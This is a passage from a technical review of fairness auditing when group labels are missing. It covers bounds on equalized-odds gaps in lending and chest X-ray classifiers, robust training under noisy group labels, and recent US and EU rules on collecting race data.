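These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities, a standard result about joint distributions with known marginals. The two limits coincide only when $p$ or $r$ is 0 or 1. Kallus and colleagues prove that determining the disparity exactly without further assumptions requires the same condition at almost every proxy value, meaning that the proxies must reveal either the group or the decision and outcome with certainty. Surnames and addresses are far too imprecise to meet this condition.

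An auditor can get a single answer by assuming that, among people with the same proxy values, group is independent of decision and outcome. The weighted estimate is correct under this assumption, which implies that 42 of the 60 members of group 1 got loans and that both groups have an approval rate of 70%. Kallus and colleagues think the assumption is often unrealistic, because a surname and an address are unlikely to capture everything that connects race with credit.

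### The tightest bounds for true and false positive rates

True positive rates are harder to bound than approval rates because the auditor knows neither how many members of group 1 would repay nor how many of those got a loan.

For each proxy value, let $m_a(Z)$ be the share of people in group $a$, and let $c_{\hat y y}(Z)$ be the share with decision $\hat y$ and outcome $y$. Averaging the two limits over all proxy values gives the largest and smallest share of the population that could be in group $a$ and have that decision and outcome:

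$$U_a(\hat y,y)=\mathbb E\big[\min\{m_a(Z),\,c_{\hat y y}(Z)\}\big],$$

$$L_a(\hat y,y)=\mathbb E\big[\max\{0,\ m_a(Z)+c_{\hat y y}(Z)-1\}\big].$$

To make group $a$'s true positive rate as high as possible, put as many accepted positives as possible in the group and as few rejected positives. To make it as low as possible, do the reverse:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_a^{\max}=\frac{U_a(1,1)}{U_a(1,1)+L_a(0,1)},\qquad \mathrm{TPR}_a^{\min}=\frac{L_a(1,1)}{L_a(1,1)+U_a(0,1)}.$$

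The difference $\mathrm{TPR}_1-\mathrm{TPR}_0$ then lies between $\mathrm{TPR}_1^{\min}-\mathrm{TPR}_0^{\max}$ and $\mathrm{TPR}_1^{\max}-\mathrm{TPR}_0^{\min}$. Kallus and colleagues prove that no narrower range is valid without more information. With two groups, anyone not assigned to one is assigned to the other, so the assignment that gives group 1 its highest rate also gives group 0 its lowest. The calculation for false positive rates uses accepted and rejected negatives instead, replacing $(1,1)$ with $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with $(0,0)$.

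The running example shows how wide the range can be. Suppose its group column was correct but the auditor no longer has it. The 2,000 people live in two neighbourhoods of 1,000, and a census shows that the north is 80% group 1 and the south is 80% group 0. Splitting each row of the original table between the neighbourhoods in these proportions gives the lender's data:

| Neighbourhood | Accepted positives | Rejected positives | Accepted negatives | Rejected negatives |
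|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 390 | 110 | 95 | 405 |
| South | 360 | 140 | 80 | 420 |

Group 1 has the largest possible advantage if it includes all 390 accepted positives in the north and its 200 members in the south are all accepted positives. It then has no rejected positives, so its true positive rate is 1. Group 0 has the remaining 160 accepted positives and all 250 rejected positives, so its rate is 160/410, or 0.39. The gap is 0.61.

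The opposite assignment gives a gap of 0.57 in favour of group 0. For false positive rates, the same steps allow differences of up to 0.46 in one direction and 0.44 in the other. The worst-case equalized-odds gap is therefore 0.61, compared with a true gap of 0.10.

Other methods give much more definite answers for the true-positive-rate gap from the same data:

| Method | What it assumes | Gap |
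|---|---|---|
| Likeliest group | Everyone belongs to the neighbourhood's majority | 0.06 |
| Weighted estimate | Within a neighbourhood, group is independent of decision and outcome | 0.036 |
| Shrinkage formula | Within a group and label, acceptance does not depend on neighbourhood | 0.10 |
| Combined-data bounds | Both data sets describe the same population | −0.57 to 0.61 |

The shrinkage formula is correct in this example because the example was built to satisfy its assumption. An auditor with only these two data sets couldn't tell that this assumption holds or that the weighted estimate's assumption fails.

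A better proxy narrows the range a lot. If each neighbourhood were 96% one group and the example were otherwise built the same way, the true-positive-rate gap would be between −0.07 and 0.25. That range still includes zero, so the auditor couldn't tell which group had the higher rate.

Real data sets are samples, so the auditor must estimate the shares at each proxy value before calculating the bounds. Small errors in these estimates can distort the bounds, especially near the points where the minimum or maximum switches from one term to the other. Kallus and colleagues add correction terms and estimate the shares on different records from those used to compute the bounds. Under their conditions, the 95% confidence interval covers the whole range of possible disparities at least 95% of the time in large samples.

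With three or more groups, the gap between one pair limits the gaps between other pairs, and the formulas no longer describe every possible combination of gaps. The researchers instead trace the boundary of the set of possible combinations by solving a series of linear programs.

### Mortgages and warfarin doses

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included self-reported race, so they could check the results. The applicants were white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander, with incomes up to $100,000. A random sample of 14,903 applications served as the lender's data, and the full set of records supplied race. The study used county, income, or both as proxies for race. The data did not show who later defaulted, so the study bounded differences in approval rates rather than error rates.

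Every range contained the true difference, but the ranges were wide, and all those comparing one race with the rest included zero. Sampling error was small, so a larger sample would barely have narrowed them. County was more informative than income, and adding income to county hardly narrowed the ranges.

The researchers also tried assuming that the racial make-up of approved and rejected applicants changes only gradually with income, and set the limit on this change as tight as the data allowed. With income as the only proxy, this narrowed the range of possible gaps enough to suggest that white applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants, or at about the same rate. The size of any gap remained unclear, as did the direction of the gap between white and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants.

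These results don't measure how well BISG itself would do, because the records had no surnames. Surnames could narrow the ranges, but only a separate test could show by how much.

The second study had true outcomes and better proxies. It used data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose safe dose varies greatly between patients. The data covered 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients whose doctors had found the right dose by adjusting it over several weeks. A linear regression predicted each patient's dose, and the researchers used doses above 35 mg a week as the positive label, "high dose". They used half the patients as the primary data set and the other half to supply the data on race.

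The proxies were current medications, variants of two genes, or both. The gene variants help predict the right dose and are correlated with race, and both relationships narrow the bounds. With the genes alone, the range showed that the algorithm had a lower true positive rate for Asian patients than for the others. With genes and medications together, the 95% interval also showed a higher rate for Black patients than for the others. None of the proxies resolved the direct comparison between white and Black patients.

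Kallus and colleagues chart the bounds for both studies but do not list their widths. The mortgage ranges did not determine the direction of any comparison between one racial group and the rest, but some of the warfarin ranges did, without any assumption about how race relates to treatment among patients with the same proxies.

### Testing a model whose decisions are known

Sometimes an auditor can query the classifier but has no single dataset of applicants with all the necessary columns. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, consider a bank that decides on loans from savings and occupation. The bank's data give the joint distribution of savings and occupation, and a census gives the joint distribution of occupation and ethnicity. Neither source shows how savings differ between ethnic groups within an occupation.

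With three yes-or-no variables, the two data sets leave two numbers in the full distribution undetermined, one for each occupation category. Their method steps through possible values of both, rebuilds the full distribution each time, and calculates the difference and ratio between the groups' approval rates. The highest and lowest values of each are the bounds.

Ramineni and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated populations and classifiers. They paired each with 25 versions of the data, 24 of them distorted so that the bank and census figures no longer matched exactly. This made 25,000 scenarios, with an average of 5,951 possible distributions in each. The bounds contained the true value every time. This result is more informative for the mismatched data, because when the two data sets match, the true distribution is one of those that fit the data and coverage is nearly guaranteed.

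The researchers also suggest using the average of the possible values as an estimate. Across all scenarios, its mean error was only −0.002 for the difference in approval rates, but the spread was ±0.151. The mean was small because overestimates in some scenarios cancelled underestimates in others. An auditor examining a single bank doesn't benefit from that cancellation, and an error of 0.15 would be larger than the whole gap in the running example. The search also quickly becomes impractical because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. The study compared approval rates without regard to outcomes, so it didn't directly test equalized odds.

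### Reporting an audit with missing groups

Missing group data can also change which remedy an audit recommends. Tomar tested this on US census survey data with four prediction tasks, including income and employment. For each task, an automated audit compared several training and post-processing methods and recommended one. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods but kept every label for the final evaluation.

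Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the second figure reflects differences between samples as well as randomness in the algorithms. A reader who saw only the 37.3% would probably blame missing labels for changes that an ordinary rerun could produce.

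The study found a similar problem with equalized-odds post-processing. The screen took cases in which a method reduced a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point and checked whether results for combined groups, such as Black women, got worse. They got worse in 94.2% of cases with post-processing, compared with 55.0% when the same check was run on pairs of uncorrected models that differed only in their random seed. Most of the post-processed models also lost too much accuracy for the audit to recommend them. Among the 1.7% that did not, results for combined groups got worse in 61.7% of cases, with a confidence interval that included 55.0%.

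Tomar therefore proposes a disclosure standard with nine fields. Auditors would publish each rate with a baseline from the same audit, the set of methods they compared, and the effects on combined groups. The standard addresses a different uncertainty from the bounds of Kallus and colleagues. The experiment always used the true groups for evaluation, so it doesn't show that auditors can measure a disparity reliably without them. An auditor without race data would need to report both the range of possible gaps and the baseline for any recommendation based on that range.

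### The law in the United States and the European Union

US regulators have used estimated race to look for disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral policy harms one protected group more than another. A lender could cause disparate impact even if its model never uses race. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means intentionally treating people differently because of their group.

In April 2026 the CFPB withdrew its support for disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), has an effective date of July 21, 2026. The new text, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" in determining discrimination.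 "Effects test" is another name for disparate-impact liability. The regulation had referred to the test since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

The Government Accountability Office, which reviews major rules for Congress, summarised the CFPB's own assessment in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB expects lenders to have lower compliance costs and less legal exposure, but lacks the data to estimate by how much. It also acknowledges that some consumers may have weaker legal protection or find it harder to get credit.

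Home loans are also covered by the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has interpreted as allowing disparate-impact claims, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) notes. So disparate-impact claims remain possible for mortgages, where lenders record race, but have lost the regulator's support for car loans and credit cards, where auditors have to infer it. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that two advocacy groups and two companies sued in a federal court in Washington on May 27, 2026, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority.

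The rule's summary lists disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes as its subjects, but not methods for estimating race. Chen and colleagues describe the existing division, in which regulators may use estimated race to assess a lender's decisions but lenders may not use it to make those decisions.

European law also makes race data hard to obtain, because the General Data Protection Regulation heavily restricts the use of sensitive personal data, including ethnicity. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception. It allowed providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and had to delete the sensitive data once they had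 corrected the bias. Bounds from census data that are too wide to show whether a disparity exists could support the case for collecting race directly.

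## Chest X-ray classifiers when patients' sex is unrecorded

The bounds for lending audits require the racial make-up of applicants at every value of the proxies, such as each pairing of surname and neighbourhood. Getting the equivalent information for images is impractical because hardly any two X-rays are alike, yet medical image collections often lack group information too. For example, dozens of radiologists annotated chest X-rays for a pneumonia-detection contest run by the Radiological Society of North America, but the data set did not include the patients' age, sex or race, so nobody could use it to compare a model's error rates for men and women.

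*Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023) gives this contest as an example of the problem. Its method uses a second model to predict the sensitive attribute from the same features, and needs only that model's two error rates to calculate the largest possible gaps in true and false positive rates between groups.

### Two error rates

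Imagine two hospitals. The first has X-rays labelled with each patient's sex but not with a diagnosis, and trains a model to predict sex. The second has X-rays with diagnoses but not sex. It runs the first hospital's model on its own images and uses the predictions as the recorded group $\hat A$. The first hospital also passes on two numbers:

$$U_0=\Pr(\hat A=0,\ A=1),\qquad U_1=\Pr(\hat A=1,\ A=0).$$

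Each $U$ is a share of all patients, not just those in one group. If a recorded group makes up half of all patients and 5% of its records are wrong, its $U$ is $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$.

The first hospital has no diagnoses and the second doesn't know anyone's true sex, so neither can tell whether the errors occur mainly among sick or healthy patients, or among patients the disease classifier flagged. The ambiguity set therefore contains every pattern of errors with these two totals.

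### The closed-form bounds

For each label $y$, let $s_{a,y}$ be the share of all people with recorded group $a$ and that label, and let $\hat\alpha_{a,y}$ be their acceptance rate. The bounds rest on what Bharti and colleagues call Assumption 1:

$$\frac{U_a}{s_{a,y}}\ \le\ \hat\alpha_{a,y}\ \le\ 1-\frac{U_a}{s_{a,y}}\qquad\text{for both groups and both labels.}$$

The assumption requires every row of the recorded table to contain at least as many accepted people, and at least as many rejected people, as there are errors in that recorded group. In the running example, each recorded group has 1,000 people, so a 5% error rate means 50 errors per group. The assumption holds because the smallest count is 75, for accepted people with negative labels in group 0.

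Write $\Delta U=U_0-U_1$. The true difference in acceptance rates at label $y$, group 1 minus group 0, then lies between $B_y-C_{1,y}$ and $B_y+C_{0,y}$, where

$$B_y=\frac{s_{1,y}}{s_{1,y}+\Delta U}\,\hat\alpha_{1,y}-\frac{s_{0,y}}{s_{0,y}-\Delta U}\,\hat\alpha_{0,y},$$

$$C_{a,y}=U_a\left(\frac{1}{s_{1,y}+\Delta U}+\frac{1}{s_{0,y}-\Delta U}\right).$$

The worst-case gap is whichever end of this range is further from zero. Setting $y=1$ gives the bound on the gap in true positive rates, and $y=0$ gives the bound on the gap in false positive rates.

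The formulas describe two extreme ways of moving people between groups. In both, all the errors have the same label. Group 1 loses a share $U_1$ of the population and gains $U_0$, so its size at that label becomes $s_{1,y}+\Delta U$, and group 0's becomes $s_{0,y}-\Delta U$. $B_y$ is the recorded difference recalculated with these new sizes. Group 1 is favoured most when everyone who joins it is accepted and everyone who leaves it is rejected. This raises group 1's acceptances by $U_0$ and lowers group 0's by the same amount, which gives $C_{0,y}$. The opposite extreme moves accepted people out of group 1 and rejected people in, which gives $C_{1,y}$.

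In the running example, $U_0=U_1=0.025$ and every $s_{a,y}$ is 0.25. So $\Delta U=0$, $B_1=0.80-0.70=0.10$, and both $C$ terms are $0.025\times(4+4)=0.20$. The true-positive-rate gap may therefore reach 0.30. For false positive rates, $B_0$ is 0.05, so the gap may reach 0.25.

Counting confirms the first figure. Suppose the 50 people wrongly recorded in group 1 are all rejected people with positive labels, and the 50 wrongly recorded in group 0 are all accepted people with positive labels. Correcting these errors gives group 1 450 acceptances among 500 people with positive labels and group 0 300 among 500. The true-positive rates are then 0.90 and 0.60, a gap of 0.30. This uses all 100 errors, so the false-positive-rate gap stays at 0.05. The two gaps can't both reach their worst case at once, but the equalized-odds gap is the larger of the two, so its worst case is still 0.30.

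The same 5% error rate has now given several answers for this example:

| What the auditor assumes about the errors | Largest true-positive-rate gap | Largest false-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5% of each row, independent of the decision | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 5% of each row, in any pattern | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5% of each recorded group, in any pattern | 0.30 | 0.25 |

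The last two rows differ only in whether the auditor knows how the errors divide between positive and negative labels. That knowledge alone could lower the bound on the true-positive-rate gap by a third.

Bharti and colleagues call the bounds tight because some distribution attains them, but they add that such a distribution is unlikely. Every mistake about sex would have to fall on patients with the same diagnosis and line up perfectly with the classifier's decisions.

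### When the assumption fails

If the running example had 100 errors in each recorded group, the formula for false positive rates would move 100 accepted people out of a row that has only 75. Group 0 would then have a false positive rate of −0.05, and the formula would give a gap of 0.45, although the largest gap any real reassignment could produce is 0.37.

Bharti and colleagues consider the assumption mild, and a developer can check it from the available data, unlike conditional independence. They explain it as a requirement that the attribute predictor perform better than the classifier. In each recorded group, the number of errors the predictor makes must not exceed either the classifier's number of false positives or its number of false negatives. Improving the disease classifier therefore makes the assumption harder to satisfy, and a classifier with almost no false positives will probably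 violate it however fair it is.

The assumption also needs to hold only for the label in question. If it holds for positive labels alone, the bound on true positive rates is still valid, which is enough to audit equal opportunity. The researchers conjecture that bounds exist without the assumption, but these would not be linear in the recorded rates and so would be harder to minimise.

### Why equal recorded rates can be the wrong target

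A developer can try to reduce a large worst-case gap by running the post-processing program of Hardt and colleagues with predicted groups in place of true ones. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives counterexamples showing that this kind of substitution generally fails for demographic parity. For equalized odds, Theorem 2 of Bharti and colleagues shows when the substitution at least minimises the worst-case gap.

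Changing the classifier changes $B_y$, which shifts the range of possible differences up or down without changing its width. The width depends only on the predictor's errors and the group sizes, so the worst-case difference is smallest when the range is centred on zero. The obvious method, equalizing the recorded acceptance rates, centres the range on zero if the two error rates are equal, but usually doesn't if they are unequal.

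If the running example's 100 errors are all people wrongly placed in recorded group 1, then $U_0=0$, $U_1=0.05$, and the true difference in true positive rates lies between 0 and 0.417. Lowering recorded group 1's rate from 0.80 to 0.70 makes the recorded rates equal, but the true rates can still differ. If the 100 misplaced people all have positive labels and were rejected, the true rates are 350/400 for group 1 and 350/600 for group 0, a difference of 0.292. If they all have positive labels and were accepted, the rates are 250/400 and 450/600, a difference of −0.125. Lowering recorded group 1's rate further, to 0.633, centres this range on zero and reduces the largest possible difference to 0.208 in either direction.

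In general, the corrected rates $\bar\alpha_{a,y}$ must satisfy

$$\frac{s_{0,y}}{s_{0,y}-\Delta U}\,\bar\alpha_{0,y}-\frac{s_{1,y}}{s_{1,y}+\Delta U}\,\bar\alpha_{1,y}=\frac{\Delta U}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s_{1,y}+\Delta U}+\frac{1}{s_{0,y}-\Delta U}\right).$$

The correction is Hardt's linear program, run on the predicted groups, with two changes. The equation above replaces the requirement of equal rates, once for each label, and the limits in Assumption 1 apply to the corrected rates as well. When $\Delta U=0$ this is Hardt's program with those limits added. (The published program reverses the signs before $\Delta U$ on the left-hand side. The signs here are those of the theorem, which the proof supports.)

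With 50 errors in each recorded group, the program corrects the running example the same way Hardt's does. The worst-case gaps fall from 0.30 and 0.25 to 0.20 each, and no classifier that satisfies Assumption 1 can get a bound below 0.20. This floor is due to the method as much as to the classifier. Tossing a fair coin for every patient gives recorded rates of one half, which always satisfy the equation, and a true gap of zero. The formula still returns 0.20 because it uses only the recorded rates, not how the classifier made its decisions.

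### Simulations, X-rays, footballers and census records

Bharti and colleagues first tested the correction on simulated data with 1,000 classifiers and an attribute predictor that was wrong about 4% of the time. When the errors were split evenly, the new correction gave nearly the same result as simply equalizing the recorded rates, and both methods lowered the two worst-case gaps to about 0.15 or less. When all the errors were in recorded group 1, the new correction still lowered both worst-case gaps, but equalizing the recorded rates raised the worst-case gap in false-positive rates above its uncorrected level. The new correction had a slightly higher expected loss.

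The main test on real data used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. One neural network predicted whether an image showed any abnormality, and another, trained on separate images, predicted the patient's sex. The sex predictor was wrong for 2.3% of images, misclassifying men as women in about 0.8% and women as men in 1.5%. The researchers resampled the test data 1,000 times and corrected the abnormality classifier each time.

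Before correction, the researchers could certify only that the true-positive-rate gap was at most about 0.10. The new correction lowered this bound to 0.06, and it did better than equalizing the recorded rates even though the sex predictor was very accurate. The loss rose slightly, and the researchers leave it to clinicians, policymakers and others to decide whether the increase is acceptable.

The result for false positives is much weaker. The recorded rates and limits in the paper's check of Assumption 1 imply that only about a sixth of the test images had no abnormality. If every error fell on these normal images, an error rate of 2.3% over all images would be about 14% among them. With these figures, the formula gives a worst-case false-positive-rate gap of roughly 0.3 even after the best correction. The recorded false positive rates were 0.22 for men and 0.19 for women. So the method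 can certify something useful about equal opportunity on CheXpert, but very little about equalized odds.

In two further tests, the classifier predicted whether a footballer earned more than the median wage, and a language model guessed the player's nationality from his name. The new correction never had a higher worst-case gap than the obvious correction, but the assumption held only narrowly. For English and Argentine players, one recorded true positive rate was 0.93, just below its upper limit of 0.94. For French and Spanish players, one recorded false positive rate was 0.10, equal to its lower limit after rounding.

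The last task used 2018 census data from California to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. The sex predictor was wrong for 7% of people, and the insurance classifier had very low false positive rates. As a result, the researchers had to drop the bound on the false-positive-rate gap and report only the bound on the true-positive-rate gap.

### The classifier with the smaller true gap

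CheXpert records patients' sex, so although the experiment hid it, the researchers could plot the true gaps beside the bounds. A reader of these plots could object that the new method may make a classifier actually less fair in order to improve a guarantee, because the classifier with equalized recorded rates can have a smaller true gap than the one with the smallest worst-case gap.

Bharti and colleagues reply that a developer who doesn't know the true groups could never see this. Such a developer can compute only the bounds, which their method minimises.

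The new method suits a developer who needs a guarantee, but may not suit one who has reason to think the errors are fairly ordinary. In the example with 100 errors in recorded group 1, suppose the errors are spread evenly across the two labels and are independent of the original decisions. If the developer cancels acceptances at random until the recorded true positive rates are equal, the remaining true gap is 0.018. Cancelling enough to centre the range overshoots and leaves group 0 ahead by 0.045. Under the most damaging pattern of errors, centring the range gives the smaller gap, 0.208 compared with 0.292 for equal recorded rates. Whether the protection is worth the larger gap under ordinary errors depends on how plausible the damaging patterns are, which can't be judged from the two error rates.

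The error rates themselves may also be wrong for the patients in question. The theory assumes that both data sets come from the same population, but a sex predictor developed at one hospital may do worse on another's older patients or different scanners, and the bounds could then be too small. Some attributes are also harder to recover than sex. Queiroz, Anjos and Berton (2024), in *Using Backbone Foundation Model for Evaluating Fairness in Chest Radiography*, grouped X-rays by features that a large pretrained image model extracted, as a substitute for recorded sex and age, and found the approach unreliable for age.

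### Choosing an attribute predictor for an audit

Unequal errors cause problems for the worst-case method, but they can help an auditor who is willing to assume conditional independence. In 2021, Awasthi and colleagues asked which attribute predictor best estimates the true-positive-rate gap when the total number of errors is fixed. If the two groups have equal numbers of people with positive labels, the best predictor is the one whose errors all fall on one group.

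Under independence, the recorded gap is a fixed fraction of the true gap, ideally as close to 1 as possible. Suppose 1,000 people have positive labels, 500 of each sex, and a predictor gets the sex of 100 of them wrong. The recorded gap is 80% of the true gap if the errors are split evenly between the sexes, and 83% if they all fall on one sex. The advantage of one-sided errors grows as the predictor becomes less accurate. With 400 errors, the recorded gap is 20% of the true gap if they are split evenly and 56% if they all fall on one sex.

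The worst-case bounds lead to the opposite conclusion. When the groups have equal recorded size, an even split of errors gives the lowest floor, though the difference is slight (0.200 versus 0.208 in the running example). A predictor built for one kind of audit may therefore not be the best for the other.

An auditor who can find out the true group of even a few people can use them to correct an estimate based on guessed groups. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on 2,883 English and German footballers, using a model to guess each player's nationality from his name. A wage classifier's true positive rates for the two nationalities differed by 0.14 on average, and the estimate of this gap from guessed nationalities was off by an average of 0.083. They then used 250 players of known nationality to estimate how much the wrong guesses had shrunk the gap, and corrected for it, which reduced the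 average error to 0.046. With only 100 such players, the average error was 0.054, compared with 0.084 for an estimate that used only those 100 players.

Independence was plausible there, since a player's name should have little to do with his age or skill rating once his nationality and wage are known. On Adult, where independence did not hold, the same correction made the estimate worse. For such cases, the researchers proposed checking the true group of the people the predictor is least certain about. This needed far fewer checks than choosing people at random, and it doesn't rely on independence. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) also combines a small sample of true groups with a large sample of predicted groups to calculate confidence intervals.

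A similar approach works when hospitals know patients' sex but have few reliable diagnoses. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) audited a CheXpert classifier for enlarged hearts using 500 images labelled by radiologists and 64,740 unlabelled ones. Adding the unlabelled images cut the variance of the estimated true-positive-rate gap by 61% and the false-positive-rate gap by 56%. The two error rates alone give only a range. This method can produce an estimate with a confidence interval because it has the sex, diagnosis and classifier's prediction for each of the 500 patients.

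### Calibration across overlapping groups

The same three researchers and a new co-author extended the approach to other definitions of fairness in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall et al., 2025). They argue that equal error rates can be a bad goal when a disease is more common in one group. For example, breast cancer is more common in older women, and forcing false positive rates to be equal across ages could mean missing more cancers in older women. They prefer requiring predicted risks to be right on average in every group (multiaccuracy), or at every level of predicted risk within every group (multicalibration).

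Let $f$ be the predicted risk, and let $g$ be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The multiaccuracy violation is $|\mathbb E[g\,(f-Y)]|$. If a predictor of group membership is wrong for a share $e$ of people, and the risk model's mean squared error is $M$, then

$$\text{violation for the true group}\ \le\ \text{violation for the predicted group}+\min\{e,\ \sqrt{M e}\}.$$

The same inequality holds for multicalibration without anything like Assumption 1, and a group can be any combination of characteristics, such as Black women over 40. Correcting the model is also simpler, because reducing the violation for a predicted group always lowers the bound for the true one, as long as the mean squared error doesn't rise. The correction therefore can't backfire as it did for equalized odds in the simulations. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) proves a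 bound of the same form for text classifiers, in which the dependence of decisions on the true attribute is at most their dependence on the predicted attribute plus a multiple of the predictor's error rate.

The 2025 study tested the method on 127,118 CheXpert scans, predicting fluid around the lungs for 14 groups defined by sex, race or both. A decision tree had a multicalibration bound of about 0.42, and correcting it on the predicted groups lowered the bound to 0.13. Two other models had bounds of 0.11 and 0.12 before correction. Their violations on the predicted groups were only about 0.03, so most of each bound came from errors in predicting sex and race, and correcting the models made almost no difference.

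These numbers are less reassuring for small groups. The violation is an average over all patients, with non-members counted as zero, so it can't exceed the group's share of patients. Any group that makes up less than 13% of patients therefore meets a bound of 0.13, even if the model's predicted risks for that group are badly wrong.

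## Training against a range of possible group distributions: income and credit data

The correction for X-ray classifiers takes a finished model and changes some of its decisions. A developer who is still training a model can instead adjust every parameter to meet the fairness requirement. Wang and colleagues train classifiers to stay within a fairness limit under every plausible pattern of errors in the recorded groups. They don't assume conditional independence, and their classifiers may use the recorded group as an input.

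Their constraints compare each group with the whole population. For equal opportunity, each group's true positive rate must be no lower than the overall rate minus a tolerance $\alpha$. For equalized odds, each group's false positive rate must also be no higher than the overall rate plus $\alpha$. In the running example, the overall true positive rate is 0.75, so with a tolerance of 0.05, the recorded rates of 0.80 and 0.70 just pass, although they differ by 0.10. A classifier can therefore meet these constraints with an equalized-odds gap above $\alpha$, and a small group's true positive rate could be far above everyone else's.

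### From recorded groups to true groups

Consider first a naive developer, who treats the recorded groups as correct. Write the constraint for true group $a$ as $g_a \le 0$, where $g_a$ is the group's average of some quantity $h$, and let $\hat g_a$ be the same average for recorded group $a$. Let $P_a$ and $\hat P_a$ be the distributions of features and labels in the true and recorded groups. If $h$ varies by at most 1 from person to person, moving a share of the probability changes the average by at most that share. A classifier that meets the constraint on the recorded group therefore satisfies

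$$g_a \;\le\; \hat g_a + |g_a-\hat g_a| \;\le\; 0 + \mathrm{TV}(P_a,\hat P_a),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. This is Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues.

The developer doesn't know $P_a$, so Lemma 1 replaces the distance with an error rate. Suppose that true group $a$ and recorded group $a$ are the same size, and that a share $e$ of the true group has a wrong entry. A share $e$ of the recorded group must then belong elsewhere, because outsiders have to make up for the missing members. For any event $E$,

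$$\Pr(E\mid A=a)=(1-e)\Pr(E\mid A=\hat A=a)+e\,\Pr(E\mid A=a,\hat A\ne a),$$

$$\Pr(E\mid \hat A=a)=(1-e)\Pr(E\mid A=\hat A=a)+e\,\Pr(E\mid A\ne a,\hat A=a).$$

The first terms are identical and cancel on subtraction, leaving $e$ times the difference between two probabilities. This is at most $e$, so the total variation distance is no larger than the group's error rate.

A true positive rate averages only over people with positive labels, so the developer should apply the bound to those people. With 5% errors in every row of the running example, the bound gives the same worst case as counting did, with true positive rates of 0.85 and 0.65 and a gap of 0.20. Group 0's rate would then be 0.10 below the overall rate. That exceeds the tolerance by 0.05, the largest excess Theorem 1 allows.

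If all the errors could fall on one label, the gap could reach 0.30, as in the X-ray bounds. The problem is worse when positive labels are rare. In a group where only 10% of people have a positive label, an overall error rate of 5% could affect half of those people.

Lemma 1 also fails when the errors change the size of a group, which happens easily with small groups. In the earlier example, where one group contained 10% of the people, an error rate of 5% in each true group meant that about 32% of the people recorded in the smaller group belonged elsewhere, so the distance can be as large as 0.32 instead of 0.05. A developer can avoid underestimating the distance by using the larger of two values, the share of true members recorded elsewhere and the share of recorded members who belong elsewhere.

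### Minimax training over total variation balls

The first robust method requires the constraint to hold for every distribution near the recorded one:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{Loss}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{Q:\ \mathrm{TV}(Q,\hat P_a)\le\gamma_a} g_a(\theta,Q)\le 0\ \text{ for every group } a.$$

The radius $\gamma_a$ is the group's error rate. If Lemma 1 applies, the true distribution lies inside the ball, so any classifier that meets the robust constraint also meets the constraint on the true group.

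In practice, each distribution $Q$ is a list of weights on the training examples. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Adjust the classifier slightly to reduce its loss plus a penalty for violated constraints.
2. Raise the penalty on constraints that fail, and lower it on those that hold with room to spare.
3. Shift each group's weights towards examples that make its constraint harder to meet.
4. If the weights have left the ball, move them back to the nearest point inside it.

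Finally, it keeps the version of the classifier with the lowest loss among those that met the constraints.

The radius and tolerance matter a great deal. In the running example, a radius of 0.05 among people with positive labels lets the worst distribution lower each group's rate by 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.05, both recorded rates must then be at least as high as the overall rate, which is possible only if the two recorded rates are equal.

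When the radius is larger than the tolerance, the only classifiers that qualify are those that accept every person with a positive label and those whose overall true positive rate is no higher than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the second kind rejects at least 95% of the people it should accept. All other classifiers fail because at least one recorded group has a true positive rate at or below the overall rate, and the worst distribution lowers that group's rate by more than the tolerance.

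### Soft group assignments

The second method trains against the bounds that Kallus and colleagues developed for auditing lenders, with the recorded group as the proxy. It requires the probability that someone recorded in group $k$ belongs to group $a$, for every pair of groups. A developer can estimate these probabilities from a separate data set that contains both recorded and true groups but no decisions or outcomes. The recorded and true groups need not use the same categories. For example, country of residence could stand in for the language people speak at home.

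The method gives each person a weight $w_a(\hat y,y,k)$, the probability that someone with decision $\hat y$, label $y$ and recorded group $k$ truly belongs to group $a$. A person's weights must add up to 1 across the true groups. Within each recorded group, they must also average to the known share:

$$\sum_{\hat y,\,y} w_a(\hat y,y,k)\,\Pr(\hat Y=\hat y,\,Y=y\mid \hat A=k)=\Pr(A=a\mid \hat A=k).$$

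For a fixed classifier, finding the worst weights is a linear program. The true positive rate is a ratio of two weighted sums, which is not linear, but multiplying the constraint by its denominator makes it so. If $r$ is the overall true positive rate, the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{Y=1\}\;w_a(\hat Y,Y,\hat A)\,(r-\alpha-\hat Y)\big]\le 0.$$

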